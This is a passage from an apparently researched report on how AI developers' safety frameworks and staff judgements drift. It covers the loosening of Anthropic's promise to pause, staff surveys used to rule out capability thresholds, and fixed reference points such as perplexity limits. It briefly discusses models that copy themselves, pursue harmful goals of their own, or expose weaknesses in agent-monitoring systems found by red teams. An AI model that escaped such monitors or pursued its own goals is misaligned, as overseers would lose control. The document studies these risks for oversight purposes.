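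The 2022 figures also can't serve as a baseline for today's insiders, because the survey covered machine learning researchers in general, many of whom had presumably never used an unreleased frontier model. Fortune notes that 10% is close to Hubinger's figure, but the similarity between one Anthropic employee's estimate in 2026 and the typical researcher's in 2022 does not show that insiders' views have stayed the same. Hubinger's own estimate may have been higher or lower in 2022, and he works on alignment, which tends to attract people who think the problem is serious.

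The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, described earlier, comes closer to what is needed because it surveys the same people repeatedly. But it was not designed to follow employees from before they use a new model until months afterwards. Neither survey can show whether working with frontier models changes a person's sense of danger.

Hubinger distinguishes between present and future models, and the before-and-after survey of insiders outlined at the start should do the same. It should include separate questions about how likely the new model is to cause serious harm and how likely any AI is to cause a catastrophe by a fixed date, because erosion of risk perception could lower the first estimate while the second stayed high. Staff would also have to trust that managers could not identify them from their answers.

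## What revisions of safety frameworks show

Old versions of a developer's safety framework remain as they were written, so anyone can compare what the company once considered dangerous, and what it promised to do, with the latest version. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed. The comparison is useful because nobody asked AI developers' staff in 2023 which abilities they would find alarming in a model, and their answers now would depend as much on how well they remember as on what they feared.

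These documents show what companies decided, and only indirectly what their staff believed. A company may relax a rule because its staff see less danger, accept more of it, or have learned that the rule was unnecessary or did not work.

### Twelve revisions compared line by line

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of them had revised theirs, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

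Zhu listed every statement in the older version of each pair that committed the company to a practice, whether worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may", then looked for its counterpart in the newer version. Zhu counted a change only if it was material, meaning that it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. A commitment that became looser in one way counted as weakened even if it became stricter in another.

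The older versions of the companies' frameworks contained 536 commitments. Of these, 230 were weakened, removed or moved to other documents, 76 were strengthened, and the rest were materially unchanged. So 75% of the material changes to existing commitments loosened a framework.

That figure leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, loosened commitments would make up only 48% of all material changes. But a new commitment can be as weak as a statement that the company "may" do something, and a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta.

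Some of the weakened commitments had used a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of automated AI research partly by progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 it replaced "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates", and in its announcement it described the definitions as "sharpened". The new baseline can rise as periods of fast progress become part of history.

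Other companies were more open. Meta disclosed in its change log that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". To measure openness, Zhu checked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision would learn of each material change. Zhu excluded xAI, which published no such accounts, leaving 392 changes to check in eight revisions by six companies.

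| Type of change | Not clearly identified | Not mentioned even in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 64% | 30% |
| Weakened, removed or moved | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 52% | 30% |

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is 18 percentage points in the first column and 3 in the second, and a 3-point gap could easily be chance. The companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. For example, a company might name the group of rules that had changed without saying that the rules were now looser.

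Vaughan's structural secrecy could explain part of this, because the people who write a change log describe the changes they had in mind and may overlook others. But Zhu points out that it would not explain why they describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings. That pattern fits an older sociological theory that organisations show outsiders stricter rules than they follow.

Zhu draws no conclusion about whether companies are vague on purpose. If a company is, its staff know that they are offering less protection than before, so they may still see the risk as clearly as they did. If nobody at the company noticed that a rule had become looser, its standards may have drifted.

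### How far to trust the count

Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes with no mention at all fell from 53% to 30%, while the share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore much more secure than the finding about how many went unmentioned.

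Two of Anthropic's revisions account for 103 of the 230 loosened commitments. Excluding Anthropic, 67% of changes still loosened a commitment.

Zhu's coding rules make some weakening likely because they rate plain statements of practice, such as "we test every model", as equal to "must", the top of the scale. A commitment that starts there can become broader or cover more models, but its wording can't become firmer. A company that promised too much in its first framework would also have to weaken its commitments later, even if its staff were as worried as ever. Nobody has made the same count for safety policies in other industries, so we don't know whether 75% is unusual.

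### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. The company was supposed to stop if it could build a more dangerous model before the safeguards for it were ready.

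The wording of that promise changed in stages. Zhu quotes the early versions. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces a parallel change in what Anthropic allowed itself to do if competitors were careless.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If competitors are careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Might loosen its own limits in an "extreme emergency" |
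| 2.0, October 2024 | "Act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime | Might loosen them if a competitor is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Keeps modest safeguards regardless, and adopts stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |

In 2024, Anthropic softened its promise to pause training but kept it for some cases. In its change log, the company described the new version as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu found no mention of the softer wording on pauses in Anthropic's account of that revision. In 2026, by contrast, the company explained at length why it was giving up the promise.

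Version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard, but it turned the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic grades itself on but is not bound to meet.

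Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on for important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, had expected some people to be upset. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), a personal post published the day the policy was released, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but conceded that it was easy to get the impression that it was binding.

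Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on its exception for careless competitors, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred an open retreat, but worried that other companies would cite it to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

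Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It commits to a delay only in narrower cases, such as when it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

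### Perception, tolerance and learning

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for revising its safety framework when it announced version 3.0: thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments were acting slowly, and no company could provide some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

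The argument about competitors mostly concerns risk tolerance. Anthropic still describes the danger as catastrophic, but it is prepared to go ahead in conditions where it once promised to stop. The company might say instead that it is choosing the smaller of two risks, because it argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Either way, the argument does not depend on the models being less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

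Slow government action matters for similar reasons. Anthropic had hoped that alarming test results would lead governments to require safeguards from every developer, but it now expects less help from governments. This is new information about politics, and it makes a unilateral promise harder to keep.

The point about safeguards does reflect learning, but about the difficulty of safety rather than the size of the danger. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company that discovers it can't build strong enough safeguards has learned something important, but it has no less reason to fear an attack.

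Anthropic also learned that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, but it complained that such uncertain results did not persuade other companies or governments to act.

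Williams and Freund also describe a reason that does concern perception. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. If that incentive influenced how staff interpreted test results, removing the promise to pause could make staff more honest about the danger, even though it also left the company freer to accept that danger.

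A less famous change from October 2024 is a more likely example of a fall in perceived risk. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. It downgraded this trigger to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it now believed that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. It explained that it had set the original threshold while still developing a better understanding of the threats. Anthropic may well have had good reason to be reassured, but the change log does not cite a particular finding, so the change could also reflect an erosion of risk perception.

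### When staff opinion decides whether a model is dangerous

Before version 3.0, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the entire job of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had built tests to rule out this ability, reasoning that a model with low scores could not do the job. A high score would not prove that a model could do the job, but would require a closer look.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model exceeded most of these limits. In one test, the model used experimental tools to make a program run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Because the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

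The survey asked whether, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, which reduced the count from five out of 16 to zero.

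But Anthropic did not describe a similar check on the eleven whose answers were reassuring, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question. Checking only the worrying answers could lower their number but never raise it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's title and wording may have encouraged staff to play down the model's abilities. One of the five people contacted had never directly answered that the model fell below the threshold. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible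 report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6*, AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of groupthink and social pressure among employees, though he did not expect this particular model to be dangerous.

When surveyed staff compared recent advances, none of them considered the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 bigger than the previous one. If progress is steady, nobody should ever rate the latest step as larger than the one before, however much the model has improved in total. The survey asked about capability rather than danger, but a shifting baseline could affect judgements of both. Erosion of risk perception would be a problem even in a larger and better worded survey, because the respondents' own judgement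 may have shifted.

The job that the question refers to can also change. Suppose an entry-level researcher did ten tasks in 2023 and a model can now do eight of them. The company will probably have new recruits do the other two and supervise the model. Staff who then say that the model can't replace a new recruit may be right about today's job, even though the model could do most of the job as it was when Anthropic wrote the threshold.

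In the same system card, Anthropic declined to rely on a biology test that mainly compares each model with earlier ones, because such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect" that hides the crossing of a threshold. It did not apply the same caution to its survey.

The published surveys can't show whether staff opinion has drifted, because Anthropic changed whom it asked. Its earlier surveys, including for Opus 4.5, concentrated on the heaviest users, but for Opus 4.6 it deliberately included other employees. The typical estimate of how much the model raised productivity was lower for Opus 4.6, which may only reflect that change. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview again includes survey results, along with task-based tests and examples of where the model falls short of Anthropic's own researchers.

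The threshold has also changed. Under the July 2026 policy, a model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect. The first pace is fairly stable, but the second depends on the company's expectations, so if staff come to expect faster progress, it will take even faster progress to cross the threshold.

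### What the dates can settle

Barkett and colleagues distinguish learning from normalization by whether a revision followed new safety information or a competitive event. The February 2026 changes are hard to classify this way. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) noted on its policy page that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

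Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6, which makes the timing of the change less suspicious, although it still looks as if Anthropic moved a limit just as a model approached it. Version 3.0 then made broader Risk Reports a regular requirement, but Williams and Freund note that it no longer commits Anthropic to showing that it has reduced such risks to acceptable levels.

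Version 3.0 also took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A comprehensive rewrite must have taken much longer than a day to prepare, so the new model can't have prompted all of it. Anthropic also didn't cite a particular rival's launch. The dates fit several explanations, and nobody outside the company knows when it made the main decisions.

The wording of the frameworks gives clearer results. Barkett and colleagues expect a company that is normalizing risk to entrench clauses that let it adjust to competitors, and Anthropic did this in two steps. It first turned an exception for emergencies into one for ordinary competition, then made competitors' behaviour part of the framework's basic design. Each step was smaller than the total change, as the claim about gradual erosion would predict.

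Anthropic did, however, keep the stricter standard in writing, as its view of what the whole industry should do, and promised to report how far its own safeguards fell short. This differs in an important way from NASA's handling of the O-rings, where the original standard of no damage lost its force. Anthropic also openly compared its new policy with its hopes from 2023, and normalization usually works because nobody makes that comparison.

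The stricter test is whether new information justified changing the original standard. The reasons given for version 3.0 explain why the promise to pause was hard to keep, but they do not show that a pause would be unnecessary, so the change fails this test. Giving up the promise looks more like a deliberate rise in risk tolerance, or an admission that tolerance had always been higher than the policy implied, than a response to learning that the old rule was too cautious.

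A smaller change in the Opus 4.6 system card is harder to judge. In a trial, people with PhD-level expertise used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of growing capability. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8, so a model now has to help people much more before it raises concern. People using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, fairly close to the old limit. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change did not affect the verdict on that model. But a later model that averaged three failures would have raised concern under the old limit but not the new one. The experts may have been right, but Thiokol's engineers also seemed right when they calculated how much erosion an O-ring could survive. Checking the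 new limit would require seeing the analysis that Anthropic relied on.

A policy is also a poor guide to what its writers feel. Executives propose changes, a board approves them, and since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to justify any material change in public, so they have legal reasons to choose their words carefully. Companies also don't always act as their policies suggest. Nine months after it dropped its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model to meet a higher safety standard. Earlier drafts of version 3.0 of its policy, with staff comments, would be better evidence of risk perception than the final text. If some employees objected, the comments could show whether their colleagues answered that the danger was smaller than they feared or that stopping would hurt the company too much.

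## Fixed reference points: capability measures, thresholds and dated forecasts

When a company revises its own safety framework, the framework can shift along with the company's sense of what is normal. A fixed reference point is a standard of comparison that is set in advance and does not change with recent experience. In the moving-baseline equation, this means setting *a* to zero, so the felt gap grows as long as capability grows.

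### Fishing limits and climate baselines

Fisheries managers use a "limit reference point", a stock size below which they consider a fish population at risk of lasting harm. In the United States, it is often half the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch. Suppose an unfished population weighs 100,000 tonnes and the largest sustainable catch comes at 40,000, so the limit is 20,000. If the population shrinks by 5% a year, every year looks much like the one before. By year 32 the stock has fallen by 81%, but a scientist who started work after year 20, when 36,000 tonnes were left, has seen a fall of only 46%. The stock also drops below 20,000 tonnes in year 32, and everyone can see that equally clearly, regardless of when they started work.

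Regional councils, whose members include state officials and people from the fishing industry, write the American limits into fishery plans. They can amend a plan only after public comment and with federal approval. Once the government finds that a stock is below its limit, the council has two years to put in place a plan that should normally rebuild the stock within ten years. About 50 stocks recovered between 2000 and 2023, by the government's count. The law does not depend on anyone feeling alarmed, because a fisher who thinks 19,000 tonnes is normal faces the same restrictions as one who remembers 100,000. Europe's system is weaker because scientists calculate the limits but ministers set the catches, and they have often exceeded the scientific advice.

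Climate science uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change measures warming from the average for 1850–1900, the earliest period with enough thermometer readings to estimate the global temperature. Weather services mostly compare today's weather with "normals", 30-year averages that they update every decade under World Meteorological Organization rules. According to Europe's Copernicus climate service, 2024 was 0.72°C warmer than the 1991–2020 normal and 1.60°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average.

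The moving baseline is useful to a farmer who wants to know what weather to expect, but it hides more than half of the warming. The World Meteorological Organization therefore also kept 1961–1990 as a fixed period for judging long-term change. The IPCC's scientists openly revise their estimates of past temperatures. In 2021 they reported that better data and methods had added about 0.1°C to their estimate of warming so far. The Paris Agreement aims to limit warming to 1.5°C, as a long-term average, but exceeding that limit triggers no penalty or other automatic response.

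These examples suggest five tests for a reference point in AI. It should be set before the results are known and kept by someone other than the developer. Any change to it should be public. It should be tied to harm, and crossing it should have a consequence. American fishing limits do fairly well on all five tests, while the climate baseline fails the last.

### Joining tests as they wear out

Tests of AI make poor reference points because models soon reach the top of the scale. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, against 25% for guessing. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, two years later, only 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Anyone who followed only MMLU would have concluded in 2025 that progress had almost stopped.

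Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which solves this problem by joining many tests together. They give each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assume that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α sets how steeply scores on a test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The table uses invented values and an α of 1.

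| Model | Capability *C* | Old test (*D* = 0) | New test (*D* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Second | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| Fourth | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The last two models get nearly the same score on the old test, and the first model scores near the minimum on the new one. Because some models have taken both tests, researchers can estimate how much harder the new one is and put all four models on one scale. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to zero.

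A long scale can reveal changes that no single test would. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. But Ho and colleagues warn that their method for detecting accelerations is unreliable on its own. When they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The scale is also not perfectly fixed. The method estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so new results can change an old model's score. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.06 in one table and 153.99 in another. The difference is small, but it would determine whether the model had crossed a limit set at 153.5.

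The more serious weakness is that the index measures ability, not danger. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a single number hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models, for instance, did better than their capability predicted on a programming test and worse on one with images. Safeguards don't affect the score, so a model that refuses to help with weapons could score the same as one that gives full instructions.

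Even as a measure of ability, the score is hard to interpret. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. By the paper's conversion, this modest-looking difference means that GPT-5 can handle tasks that take people about 48 times as long as those GPT-4 can handle.

Epoch AI is independent of the companies that train the models, and it publishes its code, although Google DeepMind paid for the paper and employed two of its five authors. Developers can also build private versions of the measure. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones, according to a profile titled *Epoch AI*. *Over eight months of progress in two* used Anthropic's scores to argue that with Claude Mythos Preview the company had made about half a year's usual progress in two months. Outsiders could not check this without trusting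 the company's tests.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which tracks text prediction and whose recent acceleration may have alarmed staff. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, reports the argument that tests of particular tasks stop being useful within a few years, whereas OpenAI has used perplexity since GPT-3.5 and falling values have reliably come before new abilities.

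Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a named milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Then the next limit would apply. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

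This would attach a consequence to a fixed reference point, but it is much less clear what harm a particular value corresponds to. On OpenAI's code, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

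Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which value of the measure. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says that perhaps nobody is testing for them. A limit at 0.70 may be sensible, but it would guard against an unknown danger, whereas a fishing limit rests on evidence of how fish populations collapse.

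In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan objected that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, that companies can shift it by changing how they train or test, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. His figures strongly support the first objection. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 both had a value of about 0.904 on the measure, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A Japanese summary of the same post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

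Mowshowitz points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Employees who had used it as their fixed reference point would have seen little progress throughout the rise of reasoning models. A moving baseline, such as the previous model, at least lets people notice the latest improvement.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov and his colleagues estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. They predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models from each model's perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume this, especially if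 a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

He also gives an example of how a company could cheat, though real cheating would be subtler. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is.

The measure is also hard to use as a standard across companies, because each company tests its models on its own private code. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that models also divide text into pieces differently, which changes the result even for equally capable models. These problems look solvable, since Ivanov corrected for the different pieces and an outside body could test every company's models on a secret collection of text. O'Shei's other objection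 would remain, which is that a model's skill at predicting text does not show what it will do with access to someone's accounts.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The measure of oversight relates more directly to danger than any capability score does. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three, but someone would still have to choose the level at which the company must act.

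### Asking every model the same yes-or-no question

Capability thresholds are dangerous abilities that safety frameworks specify in advance, so they are defined in terms of harm. One example in a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. A developer can test for this ability by asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and comparing how often they succeed.

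A new model's measured effect depends on which AI the comparison group can use. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI, 15% with last year's model and 25% with this year's. If the comparison group can use last year's model, because everyone now has it, the new model appears to add 10 percentage points. The next two models may each appear to add another 10. Only a comparison with a group without any AI shows that the total gain has reached 20 points and is still growing.

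A threshold also differs from a score. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attack. A developer could report a score, the average success rate per step, or it could set a threshold and test whether each model completes the attack in more than half of its attempts.

| Model | Success per step | Completes all ten steps | More than half the time? |
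|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 3% | No |
| Second | 80% | 11% | No |
| Third | 90% | 35% | No |
| Fourth | 95% | 60% | Yes |
| Fifth | 99% | 90% | Yes |

Staff who followed the score per step would see gains shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 4, while the model went from usually failing to usually succeeding at the whole task. These numbers are invented, but real tests show similar gaps between success on parts of a task and success on the whole. KIberblick describes a programming test, SWE-CoWork, in which the best AI agents passed nearly two-thirds of the individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. Someone who read only the first result would think these agents far more useful than they were, and could later miss when they started to complete whole tasks.

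The question has to stay exactly the same, including the network, the tools and the number of attempts. If the developer replaces the network with a harder one each year, the answer could stay "no" forever. A yes-or-no answer also gives no warning while it is still "no", and it can make a gradual change look sudden, as the record of frozen lakes can. Publishing the middle column as well would fix both problems.

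On the other tests, thresholds do worse, because developers write, apply and revise them themselves, and not always openly.

### Dated forecasts

An employee can also create a personal reference point by writing down now what would alarm her later. A useful forecast names an event that others could check, a date, the probability she gives it, and what she thinks should happen if it occurs. "If a model takes over a company's network without human help before 2029, I would want training to stop until someone explains how" is specific enough that she can be held to it. "I will worry if AI becomes too powerful" is not, because she could always decide that it hasn't.

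Such a forecast can also fix how much the event should change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that dangerous abilities will develop slowly and a 20% chance that they will develop fast. She gives the event a probability of 5% in the slow case and 50% in the fast one. Its overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 14%. If it happens, the probability of the fast case rises from 20% to 0.10/0.14, or 71%.

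If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% in the slow case and 20% in the fast one, her overall estimate should rise from 4.8% to about 15% after the event. If she still answers 5% on a survey, she may have learned something that makes the fast case less dangerous, in which case she can say what it was. If she can't, and the event no longer seems remarkable to her, that would be good evidence that her perception of risk has eroded.

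Forecasts can also test reassuring arguments. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses whether the outside world limits how fast AI can develop and whether people would see rapid progress coming. Narayanan suggests that AI agents must fail in real conditions to learn, which takes time and willing users. Someone who finds this reassuring could name a job that an agent should not be able to master before a certain date without long real-world trials. If an agent masters the job before that date without such trials, that person should be less reassured.

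Publishing a forecast, or leaving a copy with someone outside the company, stops its author from quietly rewriting it. But it doesn't oblige anyone to act, so an employee may be alarmed, as she said she would be, while her company carries on. The company could use its staff's forecasts to trigger a review, although people might then name only events they expected never to happen.

### Fresh evidence for each model

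A developer could instead require a case for releasing each model that does not rely on the clean record of earlier models. This would address the mistake of treating eight different models as eight trials of the same model.

Pooling tests from successive models can greatly overstate the evidence about the newest one. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model takes a certain forbidden action in fewer than 0.1% of tests. If the action never occurs, this requires 2,995 tests, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. A developer that ran 1,000 clean tests on each of three successive models might add them up and conclude that the newest one passes. Adding them is valid only if all three models behave alike, which is what the developer was testing. With 95% confidence, the newest model's own 1,000 tests show only that its rate is below about 0.3%.

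Under this rule, a model without enough evidence automatically stays unreleased. The rule also returns the burden of proof to those who want to go ahead, who were supposed to carry it before Challenger's last flight. But the developer has to set the pass mark before the results arrive, or staff could decide afterwards that 0.3% was good enough. The rule also depends on tests that resemble real use.

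The table compares the candidates with the two examples from outside AI.

| Reference point | Set in advance | Kept by someone else | Changed only in public | Tied to harm | Has a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fishing limit | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1850–1900 climate baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Epoch index | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Perplexity limit, as proposed | Yes | No | Not assured | Weakly | Yes |
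| Developer's capability threshold | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Often |
| Published dated forecast | Yes | If an outsider holds a copy | Yes | If its author chooses | No |
| Fresh evidence for each model | If the pass mark is | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes |

No candidate passes every test, but combining them could make up for their individual weaknesses. For example, an outside body could keep a few yes-or-no questions about serious harms, require fresh evidence on each, and use the Epoch index only to decide when a new model differs enough to need testing early. No AI developer has tried such an arrangement, and no experiment has tested whether fixed reference points keep staff alert. The fishing example suggests that reference points can be useful even if staff are not alert, as long as crossing one has a consequence.

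### When the early threshold is wrong

One argument against fixed thresholds is that people set them before a model exists, when they know less than those who later test it. They may choose an ability that turns out to be harmless, as OpenAI arguably did with GPT-2, or a test that models can pass without having the dangerous ability. Keeping a bad threshold wastes effort, delays useful products, and may lead staff to take the next rule less seriously.

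Thresholds do need revision, but a developer can revise one and keep the old one for comparison. After each change, it could report every new model's result against both the old and new thresholds, with the evidence for the change. Climate scientists similarly publish new normals while still comparing temperatures with those of 1850–1900. Anthropic would then have to report when a model's result fell between its old and new limits for the virus-reconstruction trial, and readers could judge the reason for the change when it affected the outcome.

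Reporting how far models have passed an old threshold also helps to distinguish learning from eroded risk perception. A company with good evidence that the threshold was too strict loses little by reporting this distance. If the company has merely become used to its models' capabilities, each report will show the distance growing while the explanation for accepting it stays the same.

If a developer reports ten times in a row that a model has crossed a limit from 2024, and nothing follows, readers will start to ignore the warning. The developer could reduce this problem by reporting the distance from the old limit, which changes with each model, and by requiring a new decision whenever that distance doubles. It could also retire a limit once outsiders agree that the evidence has shown it to be mistaken.

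## Outside red teams, resident assessors and rotation

Staff who have grown used to their models may be lenient when judging whether one has crossed a threshold, so developers can ask outsiders to judge instead. Outsiders who have not followed every version of a model may be alarmed by behaviour that staff now accept. They also gain nothing from the model's release, and they can tell the public what they found if their contracts allow it.

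Not every outsider has all these advantages. A university researcher may use AI as heavily as the developer's staff do, a former employee may still own shares, and a consultant with a confidentiality agreement may be able to report only to the managers who hired him.

### What different outsiders can find

An outside red team searches a developer's models or safeguards for dangerous failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Each exercise took three weeks, and both uncovered new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Findings like these can persuade even staff who aren't alarmed, because the staff can repeat the attacks themselves. But a red team examines only what the developer gives it, and only until the exercise ends.

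Outsiders also test models shortly before release, as OpenAI has allowed since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late can miss some dangers, because a model can do harm inside the company long before it is released. Tests of a finished model reveal little about whether the company's monitors cover every use of it or how staff respond to an alert.

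Resident assessors, also called embedded evaluators, work at the company for weeks or months, so they may see training records and talk to the people who handle warnings.

An auditor compares a company's practice with an existing standard. This works well if the standard is sound, but it can miss normalization of deviance. Once NASA had accepted up to 0.090 inches of O-ring erosion, an auditor who checked flights against that limit would have passed a ring that had lost 0.080 inches. To catch the problem, the auditor would have had to ask why the limit was no longer zero.

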